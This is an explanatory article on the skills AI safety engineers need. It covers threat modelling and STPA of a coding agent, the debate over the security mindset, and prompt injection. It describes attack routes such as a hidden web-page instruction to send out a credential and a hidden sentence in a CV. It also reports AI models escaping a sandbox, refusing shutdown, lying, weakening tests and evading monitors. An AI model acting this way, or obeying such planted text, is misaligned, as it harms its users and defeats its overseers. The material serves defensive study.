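# The skills AI safety engineers need: cybersecurity, machine learning and where they meet

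## What AI safety engineers do and the two fields they draw on

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety engineer builds, tests or runs the measures that keep an AI system from causing harm, whether through a user's misuse, an outsider's attack or the system's own faults. Most of the methods come from two older fields. Machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples, explains how an AI model comes to behave as it does. Cybersecurity, the defence of computers, networks and data against intruders, contributes isolation, tight control of permissions and the habit of thinking like an attacker.

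A company might train a language model and want to sell it as an office assistant that can read a customer's email and files, search the web, run short programs and send messages. Before release, somebody has to work out how this could go wrong. The assistant could delete the wrong folder, a fraudster could use it to write scam letters, or a stranger could email it an instruction that it then carries out. Somebody also has to study the model itself, because the way it learned affects which of these failures are likely. The company will want safeguards, such as a classifier (a second model that screens requests and answers), and engineers have to attack those safeguards to test them. The tests should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that a program the model writes cannot reach the company's other machines. The files that hold the trained model also need guarding, because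 anyone who copies them has the model.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests before release had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in its career review *AI security* that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, escaped from a sandbox during training.

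### The machine learning an engineer needs

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections whose strengths are set by numbers called weights. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the mistake less likely. Bengio and colleagues describe an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers might learn to combine these into faces, though nobody wrote a rule for either. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which number in the billions in a large model, so an engineer cannot find its faults by reading its source code as she might with ordinary software.

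Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the list a probability of coming next. A program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Pre-training, the first stage of development, takes the most data and computing power, according to the glossary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). In this stage, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text. The usual penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty.

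The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may not measure what the developer wanted. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, mention two systems that went wrong in this way without being attacked. One paused a game to avoid losing it, and the other touched a football repeatedly because it earned credit for possession.

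Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which is built around a mechanism called attention. For each token, a layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token with the keys of that token and the ones before it, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. These shares determine how much each token's value contributes to the result. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", the calculation at "was" can draw heavily on "dog" and hardly at all on "cats". In the office assistant, the company's instructions, the customer's request and a stranger's email all enter the model as one sequence and go through this same calculation. Training can teach the model to give the email less authority, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

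The model only turns tokens into probabilities, so it cannot send an email by itself. Other software has to read the model's output, recognise a request to send an email, and send it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls such additional software "scaffolding" and gives the example of an AI system that gets access to a calculator. An engineer who wants to stop the assistant from emailing confidential files can train the model so that it rarely outputs such a request, or add a check to the scaffolding that blocks it. Training makes these requests less frequent, while a correctly written check blocks them every time, but only in the cases its author thought of.

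She also has to test the whole product. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after pre-training and from extra computing power when the model runs. She would therefore learn rather little about what customers will get by testing only the pre-trained model.

### The security an engineer needs

Security work starts from an opponent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe the problem as the interplay of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset is anything of value, such as the weights, the training data, the computers or the job the system does. The adversary could be a criminal group, a state or a disloyal employee, and the vulnerability is the weakness that lets the adversary in. Defenders try to preserve the asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies a customer's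 mail through the office assistant violates confidentiality. A saboteur who plants false material in the training data damages its integrity, and someone who floods the assistant with requests until it stops working makes it unavailable.

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The assistant has an obvious one where email from strangers enters the model. A second, where the model's output enters the scaffolding, is easy to miss because the company owns both sides. If the scaffolding carries out every command the model outputs, anyone who can email the customer may be able to use the assistant's permissions.

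The usual answer is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs permission to read mail but not to send it. A model without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whether by mistake or at an attacker's request. These limits also make the assistant less useful, and customers may have bought it precisely because it can send mail.

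Defence in depth means layering several measures so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. Developers now combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025). Layers add less protection when they miss the same attacks. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten and the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Attackers look for methods that get past every layer, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

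The two fields also differ in what they count as a good result. Machine-learning researchers commonly measure how often a model is right on a set of test cases. This measure is sensible for ordinary use but poor when an attacker keeps trying. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests, an attacker who sends a thousand will get about ten through, and may need only one.

### Safety and security

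Lin and colleagues use a message sent over a noisy line to explain that security, unlike safety, involves defending against an intelligent adversary. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to see whether noise has changed anything. But someone who alters the message on purpose can also compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against deliberate changes.

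Their medical cases show the same split. Misreading an X-ray because of a flaw in the image is a safety failure for an AI system, while the theft of patient records from such a system is a security failure. When a hijacked self-driving car crashes, the failure is both, because the breach leads directly to the injury.

Lin and colleagues want to reserve "AI safety" for unintended harm. The *Interim Report* of 2024 often uses the term for protection against AI-related harms in general, and uses "AI security" for protecting AI systems from technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaked weights. The wider sense of "AI safety" seems to fit an engineer's job better. If an AI assistant deletes a folder, the loss is the same whether it misunderstood its owner or obeyed a stranger, and the same restriction on permissions prevents both. The distinction between accidents and attacks still matters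 when engineers choose tests, because a sample of ordinary requests can reveal accidents but will mostly miss attacks.

People don't yet use the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" consistently. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) agreed that AI security means protecting models from external threats, but disagreed about how much "safety" covers. Language is part of the problem. English is one of the few languages that have separate words for the two ideas, according to the Center for AI Policy in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), while Chinese uses *ānquán* for both.

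The British government prompted that remark on 14 February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Yet in the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he also said that its work "won't change". Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, risks from the models themselves are a safety problem. The Center for AI Policy worried that the new name reflected a narrower focus, but Kyle's letter suggests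 that the institute still covers at least this safety problem.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "AI safety engineering" goes back to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He gave a talk called "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics is a Wrong Approach" at a conference in Thessaloniki. The *Program* (2011) lists it for 4 October 2011. According to the organisers, the written version appeared in a conference volume in September 2012 with a copyright date of 2013, so citations give the later year.

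In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) proposed making machines "inherently safe and law abiding" rather than giving them the ability to make moral judgements, as researchers in machine ethics wanted to do. He argued that people do not agree on one ethical code, and that a machine as moral as a human would still sometimes act immorally. In a later interview with Muehlhauser, he compared his approach to product design, where the designer cares about whether the system strictly follows its specification.

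Much of the chapter is about security. Yampolskiy defines the confinement problem as how to keep an AI system in an environment from which it cannot exchange unauthorised information with the outside, through either legitimate or covert channels. One of his answers is to ask the system only questions that people could eventually answer without it, such as which of two promising cancer treatments to test first. The reply fits into a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Experts he calls "AI safety engineers" would vet each question, and each of them would need to know both the design of the AI and its confinement environment.

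Yampolskiy has a background in cybersecurity. He wrote his doctoral thesis on security for online poker and developed ways to detect automated players, as he told UofL News in *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence could harm humanity* (2024). He also founded and directs the university's Cyber Security Lab, according to his World Economic Forum profile. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker date his coinage of the phrase to 2010, but they allow that someone may have used it informally before and note that "Safe AI" appeared in the title of a 1995 article.

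### Four kinds of job

Present-day employers have far more ordinary products to protect than the superintelligent machines that Yampolskiy had in mind, and they advertise the work under many titles. The jobs fall roughly into four kinds:

- Safety research engineers run experiments on models to learn how training shapes behaviour and how to test for dangerous abilities. The testing is a research problem in itself, since Bengio and colleagues find that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use. This job leans most on machine learning.
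- Safeguards engineers build and run the classifiers, monitoring and automatic evaluations around a model in service. They need machine learning and the engineering of large, fast systems, plus a sense of how people will try to get round a filter.
- AI security engineers attack and defend the model and its scaffolding. They deal with planted instructions, corrupted training data and stolen weights, and some design controls for a model that might itself work against its operators. They need both fields at once.
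- Security engineers at AI organisations protect the networks, staff accounts and cloud systems on which everything else runs. Their work is closest to conventional cybersecurity, though the assets include model weights. The theft they have to prevent may be as mundane as an employee copying files to a personal account, one of the routes that 80,000 Hours lists.

Job titles are a poor guide to which of these kinds a job belongs to. Anthropic's advertisement *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards* is for a safeguards engineer, but the title does not contain the word "safety". The engineer would work with separate teams for safeguards, security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). Conversely, 80,000 Hours warns that many jobs in "AI security" are conventional cybersecurity work with AI tools.

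The profession seems to have no agreed definition and no licence. The lack of a definition is plausible because people disagree over the word "safety", and 80,000 Hours describes AI security as a very young field whose core ideas are still coming together. The evidence on licences is weaker because it comes from a single job advertisement, in which Anthropic asks for a safeguards engineer with a degree in a related field or equivalent experience and mentions no licence.

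## Working out how an AI system can fail

Engineers need to know which failures a safeguard should prevent before they can build or test it. Security engineers look for these failures through threat modelling. They write down what they are protecting, from whom, the ways it could be harmed, and a countermeasure for each. 80,000 Hours lists threat modelling among the especially valuable skills for AI security, because the threats change quickly and someone has to work out which matter most. Engineers in aviation and chemical processing have long used hazard analysis to find how a system can cause harm without an attacker.

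Both methods apply to a coding agent, which is a language model with scaffolding that lets it carry out a programming task on its own. Suppose a software company gives one to its developers, and a developer asks it to fix a bug. The agent reads the code, looks up documentation on the web, edits files and runs commands on a company machine to test the result. It then uploads its changes to the repository, the shared store of the company's code, using a credential, a secret string used in place of a password. A colleague reviews the changes and merges them into the main branch, the official version of the code, and an automatic process delivers that version to customers within minutes.

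### Building a threat model

Most versions of the procedure begin with the assets. Here the obvious ones are the source code, the credential and the machine, but the list should also include the customers' computers, because they run whatever reaches the main branch. The engineer should also write down what the credential opens. If someone created it in a hurry, it may allow changes to all forty of the company's repositories, so a bug fix in one would put the other thirty-nine at risk.

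She then lists the actors and describes them by what they can already do. A stranger can publish a web page or comment on a public bug report. The author of a free software package can change code that thousands of companies download. A disgruntled developer can give the agent a malicious task. Engineers disagree about whether the model itself is an actor, and she can leave it off the list for now.

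The engineer then draws a diagram of the system and marks the trust boundaries. These are the points where web text enters the model, the model's output enters the program that runs commands, downloaded packages enter the machine, and the agent's changes enter the main branch.

A route to harm connects an actor to an asset across these boundaries, and is worth writing out step by step. For example, a stranger publishes a page that looks like documentation but contains a hidden instruction to send the agent's credential to a certain web address. The agent finds the page while looking up an error message. The model outputs the command, the scaffolding runs it, and the stranger can then use the credential to change forty repositories. This is prompt injection, the same kind of attack that could reach the office assistant through a stranger's email. The attack needs every step to succeed, so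 the company can stop it by blocking any one of them.

The company could train the model to ignore instructions in web pages, screen the pages with a classifier, or block connections to unfamiliar addresses. A better measure would be to move the credential off the machine and into a small separate service. The service would accept only requests to upload changes to a new branch of the repository the agent is working on. The agent would then have no credential to give away, even if the model followed every instruction it read.

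Some risk remains. A planted instruction can still lead the agent to write a weakness into the code it uploads, and the reviewer may miss it. The agent also needs access to some websites, and an attacker may be able to collect stolen code through one that lets anybody post comments. The engineer records the remaining risks, who accepted them and what changes would require reassessing them, such as a new tool or model version.

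### Checklists for finding attacks

An engineer who starts from a blank page finds only the routes she happens to think of, so many teams also use a checklist. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised one of the best known, STRIDE, at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for six kinds of threat, and the engineer considers each of them at each part of her diagram:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else. A stranger's page could pass for the official documentation of a package.
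- Tampering is unauthorised change, for example to a package that the agent downloads.
- Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something. If the agent uploads its changes under the developer's name, nobody can later tell which of them wrote a given line.
- Information disclosure would occur if the agent printed the credential into a log that the whole company can read.
- Denial of service makes a system unusable. A page that sends the agent round in circles could use up the month's computing budget.
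- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers that one should not have. Someone who could only publish a web page ends up running commands on a company machine.

STRIDE makes the search more thorough, partly because it includes repudiation, which is easy to overlook. But it predates language models and doesn't help find weaknesses that come from training.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a public catalogue called ATLAS of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, ATLAS lists the attacker's aims in rough order, from scouting the target to doing damage, and groups the known techniques under each aim. It also contains case studies, some of real attacks and some of demonstrations by researchers. One of the techniques is data poisoning, in which an attacker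 plants material in training data to change how the model behaves. An engineer studying a diagram of the finished agent could miss this, because it happens before the company has the model.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers publish lists of common software weaknesses, has two lists that apply to the agent. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first. It also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. The credential for forty repositories is a clear example. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, covers problems that hardly arise with a simple chatbot, such as false material in an agent's long-term memory, errors that spread from one agent to another, and people approving an agent's suggestions because they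 have come to trust it.

A list of ten items is quick to go through and suits a first review, but it covers only what tends to go wrong in general. The forty repositories and the automatic delivery to customers are particular to one company, whose engineers have to work out for themselves how such facts combine.

### Failures without an attacker

Threat modelling and its checklists mostly assume that somebody wants to do harm. But an AI agent could also wreck a product when everyone involved is trying to help.

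Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that covers such cases. Many older methods trace an accident to a part that broke. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using one of these methods, fault tree analysis, partly because it assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control over AI may not have. STPA starts instead from control loops, in which people and programs give commands, other people and programs carry them out, and information about the result flows back. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in such a loop works properly.

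*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies the four steps of this analysis to AI systems. First, the analyst identifies the losses she wants to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. For the coding agent, one loss is damage to customers' data, and one hazard is harmful code on the main branch. Second, she draws a diagram of who controls what. The developer directs the agent, and the agent changes the code. Test results and logs go back to the developer and to a security team that can stop the agent.

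In the third step she takes each command in the drawing and considers how it could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways. For the command to stop the agent, they might look like this:

- Nobody gives the command when it is needed, because the alert went to someone on holiday.
- Somebody gives it when it does harm, halfway through a change to a database, and leaves the records half in the old format and half in the new.
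- The command comes too late, after the harmful code has reached customers.
- The stop ends too soon, before anyone has found the cause.

A full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. An example with all five is "The security team stops the agent too late, when a colleague has already merged its change, so that harmful code stays on the main branch". In the last step, the analyst works out what could cause the unsafe control action.

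Carlucci and colleagues did this for a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, reconstructed from public documents. They assumed the company already had logging, sandboxes and human review. One of the unsafe actions they found was a stop command that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output. They traced it to two kinds of delay. The controller may see the need to act but have to wait for an internal decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the controller. The command can therefore arrive too late without any attacker being involved, even if the monitor and the security team are both right. They also questioned whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough given how fast agents act. An agent that ran a command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in that time.

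The same researchers also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts use to look for ordinary variations in daily work that together become dangerous. One pattern begins when the company updates the model but keeps monitor settings that suited the old version. In another, exceptions to the rules accumulate over months, and the number of changes grows while the number of reviewers does not. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation along with the code and end up checking that the code matches the explanation. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

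*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a different product, a language-model tool that helps people write hazard analyses. The analysis found a call to the model that nobody logs, two documents attributed to different versions of the model without any notice, a report that goes out by email with errors unresolved, and a tampered description that steers the tool's results. An engineer looking for attackers would probably have found the tampering, but would have had little reason to ask about the email.

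Threat modelling and STPA overlap. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats the security term "vulnerability" as an equivalent of "hazard", and its glossary avoids the word "accident" so that it also covers deliberate misuse. A good threat modeller would also notice some of the delays. The advantage of using STPA is that she would systematically examine every command in the system, including those an attacker would ignore.

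Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts applying this procedure to the same documents would find different hazards. They did not rank the hazards they found, and they had no records from a real company to confirm that any of them occurs. An engineer should therefore treat such a list as things to check.

Using both methods, the company might make the following list. "None" in the second column means the failure can happen without anyone intending harm.

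| Failure | Actor | Measure | Security knowledge needed to see it | Machine-learning knowledge needed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Stranger who publishes a web page | Keep the credential in a separate service that can only upload to a new branch | What a credential opens, and how data can leave a machine | Training makes a model less likely to obey text it reads but does not rule it out |
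| Malicious package | Someone who registers a package name that models tend to invent | Allow installation only from an approved list | Installing a package can run its author's code | Models sometimes output plausible names of packages that do not exist, and may repeat them |
| Weakened tests | None | Keep the original tests out of the agent's reach and run them again there | Anyone who can edit a check can defeat it | Training that rewards passing tests can also reward changing them |
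| Deleted data | None | Give the agent a disposable copy of the files and no access to live data | What a command can reach from a given account | A model can lose track of its situation during a long task |
| Outdated monitor | None | Retest the monitor before each model upgrade and restrict the agent until it passes | How alert settings go stale | A new version of a model can behave differently on the same task |
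| Late stop | None | Hold each change back from customers until the monitor has checked it | How long an alert takes to reach someone who can act | How many steps an agent can take in that time |

The malicious package best shows why the company needs both fields. A security engineer knows that criminals register misspelt versions of popular package names and wait for somebody to mistype one, and a machine-learning engineer knows that language models make up names. Neither fact alone suggests that a criminal could collect and register the names that models make up. Most of the failures in the table involve no attacker, but that is due to the choice of examples and doesn't show how often accidents and attacks happen.

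### The case for the security mindset

The table does not list the model itself as an actor, but some engineers would add it. According to 80,000 Hours, a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its users did not intend, could act much like a human attacker. It might have wider access than any single employee, act faster than people can intervene, and hide messages in innocent-looking text. OWASP's list for agents includes an entry for "rogue agents", which depart from their intended task whether or not an outsider caused them to.

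The argument over whether to think this way is largely about the "security mindset", a phrase that the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. In one example, a customer got her car back from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name. Most people would be pleased at how easy it was, but a security professional would wonder who else could collect the car. Someone thinking the same way about the coding agent would notice that, because it can look things up on the web, anyone with a website can put text in front of it. Schneier suspected that this way of thinking is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, but he offered no evidence beyond his own experience.

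Some of his readers objected that good engineers think about failure too. Pat Cahalan replied in the comments that engineers mostly consider failures nobody designs, such as floods and lightning, while security professionals consider an intelligent opponent. He added that the engineer is often the better one to listen to, because natural failures are often far more likely than malicious ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extended Schneier's idea to AI. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, a security professional asks a philanthropist to imagine a program that accepts about a thousand characters of input. Of roughly 10^2400 possible inputs, perhaps 10^100 make the program misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an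 intelligent opponent who understands the program might. The security professional then says that the opponent matters less than the optimisation, meaning any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes. Training an AI model is such a force, so on this view an engineer needs the security mindset even when nobody is attacking.

The dialogue divides the mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" is imagining attacks and blocking them. The rarer skill is removing the assumptions that the system's safety depends on. A programmer with ordinary paranoia hides the file of users' passwords, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Yudkowsky's expert stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can compare with a new login but cannot practically turn back into the password. An attacker who reads the file gains much less. The company faces the same choice over its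 agent. It can filter web pages for suspicious phrases and keep adding phrases as attackers invent new ones, or it can take the credential off the machine so that the credential's safety no longer depends on the filter.

Yudkowsky draws a similar lesson from a case in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, Princeton CITP's response to Schneier's essay. Companies sent customers email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. The person who registered it received the replies and returned messages, some containing bank statements. Yudkowsky advises preventing such oddities without first working out whether anybody could exploit them. This seems sound when prevention is easy. It is harder to follow with a language model, because the model does odd things every day and a company that treated each of them as an emergency would never release anything.

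Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety must ensure that no attack gets past the safety mechanisms. They think failures of present-day, narrow AI are about as serious as those in cybersecurity, but a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) cites them as defining AI safety as "an extreme subset of cybersecurity".

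The arithmetic supports them where failure is irreversible. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a failure each week has only about a 59 per cent chance of lasting ten years. But they also say no security system is ever completely safe, so an engineer cannot simply aim for zero failures. She can try to make failures reversible, as most of the coding agent's are. The company can restore deleted files from a backup and withdraw a faulty version of its product, but it cannot take back source code that a stranger has copied, which is a reason to spend more on that row of the table.

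### Pope's objection and the replies

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 per cent, thinks that security thinking is a poor fit for machine learning. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he gives examples of changes that neural networks tolerate. An engineer can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer with little loss of performance. She can also record how training on a task changed a model's weights, then add that change to another copy of the model to give it the same skill. Doubling the size of a model usually causes no disaster, whereas rearranging the steps of an encryption scheme can ruin it.

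These results show that a network tolerates changes that weren't chosen to do damage, so they don't settle much about attacks. Yudkowsky's point was that a system can survive any number of random inputs and still fail on one chosen to break it. Pope himself notes that ChatGPT behaves as intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly fails against a clever user.

His argument about adaptation is stronger. He writes that a defence blocking 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to get round it. But a method that gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time will keep doing so, because the training algorithm does not search for ways round it. He adds that the attacks on ChatGPT come from its users, not from the model.

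Suppose that a coding agent wrongly edits a test in one task out of a hundred, and that developers give it 300 tasks a month. The company can expect about three such edits a month if nothing else changes. Now suppose that the agent also follows one in a hundred of the instructions that attackers hide in web pages. An attacker can try several hundred wordings, find one that works and put it on every page they control, so the rate of successful attacks will rise above one in a hundred.

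Pope limits his claim to the part of alignment that concerns training a model to have good values, and he concedes that a bad enough failure there would make the AI itself an adversary. His 99 per cent is a share of training attempts. A company usually gives all its developers copies of one model, so if that model came from the one attempt in a hundred that failed, every copy would have the same faulty values. Pope suggests training several models and comparing them, which would help unless they all had the same fault.

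Several replies address where an adversary would come from. In *where does adversarial pressure come from*, a sceptic accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat its safeguards, but asks why anyone would have one in the first place. The post grants that the question is legitimate. A longer reply, *training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, answers that a learning system puts pressure on false assumptions even if it has no hostile aims. Suppose that trainers reward an AI programmer for good performance and penalise it for any security holes they find. They give full marks to a program with a hole they cannot find, and training makes such programs more likely.

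The mechanism requires only graders who miss things, not superintelligence, and it could produce the weakened tests in the table. Pope would probably accept it, since he advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions and says that avoiding this is not easy. The two sides still disagree about how often graders reward the wrong thing without noticing, though neither gives a figure, and about whether the resulting habits make an AI anything like an opponent.

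In *Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a security practitioner who has attacked and defended systems professionally since 2000 makes a simpler argument. Software has a security feature only if somebody designs it in, and the practitioner expects the same of alignment. That may be right, but the argument applies a lesson from security to machine learning, and Pope rejects that step.

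Pope also has support from people who think his opponents have adopted only part of the security tradition. According to *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, people in computer security get credit for a proposed failure only after demonstrating it, and researchers had demonstrated hardly any of the failures that pessimists predict, except in toy systems. The claim about demonstrations has become harder to maintain. By 2026, 80,000 Hours was reporting that models had refused to shut down, lied to people about their plans and gained access to unauthorised systems. These incidents show that the behaviour occurs, but an engineer cannot tell from them whether she is dealing with an opponent or with a component that fails in alarming ways.

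### What changes in the example

She may not have to decide whether the model is careless or hostile for every row of the table, because three of the measures hardly depend on the answer. The service that keeps the credential accepts the same single request in either case. A disposable copy of the files limits the damage from both mistaken and deliberate deletions. Holding changes back from customers until the monitor has checked them also works in both cases, if the monitor can recognise the harm. Yudkowsky recommends this kind of arrangement, in which an AI system waits for an operator's approval and nobody has to press a stop button in time.

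The other three rows change. If the model is merely unreliable, rerunning the original tests will catch most cases where it weakened them. An opponent could instead leave the tests alone and write code that passes them all but fails on a rare input of its choosing. The company would then need tests the agent has never seen and a reviewer who studies the code before reading the agent's explanation.

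Retesting the monitor before an upgrade raises a similar problem. If the model is unreliable, a good sample of ordinary tasks shows roughly how often the monitor will miss something. But a hostile model might behave well whenever it recognised a test, so a good result would be weaker evidence. FRAM has the same limitation because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if an agent adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring.

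The approved list of packages still keeps out malicious code from outsiders. But if the opponent is the agent writing part of the product, it can add harmful code directly, without a malicious package. The table needs another row for code that the agent sabotages on purpose.

Treating the model only as an opponent would have its own drawbacks. The engineer would have little use for its past error rate, which is the best guide to where an unreliable component will fail next. She would also have to discount its warnings about its own work, though an honest but unreliable agent can save a reviewer time by flagging parts of its work as uncertain. Independent review would also take a lot of time. If the agent produced 50 changes a day and each took half an hour to review, the company would need 25 hours of review a day, or about three full-time reviewers.

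It therefore makes sense to list the model both as a component with an error rate and as a possible actor, and to decide how far to act on the second entry according to the effort required. The company could reserve the half-hour reviews for code that handles logins, payments and the delivery of updates, where one hidden flaw could do the most harm. It would rely on the ordinary tests for a change to the colour of a button.

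## Using knowledge of model architecture and training to find weaknesses

Some weaknesses come from a language model's design, its training or the way a company runs it, and a diagram of the surrounding software will not show them. Researchers have documented four that a security engineer without machine-learning knowledge would probably miss or misjudge. Each resembles a problem she already knows, which helps her notice it but can also lead her to the wrong fix.

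### Instructions and data in one sequence

Prompt injection, the attack that threatened the coding agent's credential, looks like SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site builds each command by pasting whatever a visitor types into "find the customer named ...". A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it and return every customer's record.

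Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database then treats that text as a name, even if it looks like SQL.

Language models have no equivalent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous, and he has noticed many web security specialists doing it. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens, as it does the instructions and emails in the office assistant.

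Chat systems mark the parts of this sequence with reserved tokens, which show where the company's instructions end and the customer's message begins. These tokens don't supply the missing boundary, because a transformer processes them like any others, and their effect on its behavior depends entirely on training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

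*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that nobody can perfectly prevent prompt injection in a model that represents instructions and data in the same space, unless something enforces a separation. That exception matters because ordinary computers also keep programs and data in one memory, and engineers made them safer by combining protections in the hardware, the running software and the programming languages. Somebody may yet do the same for language models, though David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have as complete a fix as SQL injection does.

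StruQ is the nearest thing so far to a parameterised query. As *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes it, StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and relies on a model specially trained to follow only the instruction channel. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot retrain it, so it cannot use this method. *ResumeShield* (2026), which deals with CV screening, regards this kind of training as the strongest evidence that separation can work, but stresses how much access to the model it requires. It also warns that a second language model asked to spot injected instructions may follow them too.

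Even perfect separation might not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can misdirect an agent that ignores every instruction from outsiders. If an agent pays invoices and a fraudster sends one with his own account number on it, the agent may pay him without disobeying anyone.

David C therefore recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts they can fix a language model, so they should limit what it can do. He likes the rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's permissions should drop to those of the person whose text it is reading. While reading a CV, the recruiter's model could then return a score but not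 send invitations or open other candidates' files.

The candidate could still raise his score with the hidden sentence, since he can reword it to get past a filter. A recruiter who cannot accept that risk should probably not use a model for scoring.

### What the output layer gives away

Security engineers know that an interface can reveal more than its designers intended, as when an error message includes the names of database tables. A language model's output probabilities also reveal information about the model's last layer, though they look harmless because they seem to describe only the next word.

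After processing a sequence, a transformer has a list of d numbers called the hidden state, h. The output layer multiplies h by a table of weights, W, which has V rows (one for each token in the vocabulary) and d columns. The result, z = Wh, is a list of V scores called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. V is usually much larger than d. In Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, V is 32,000 and d ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

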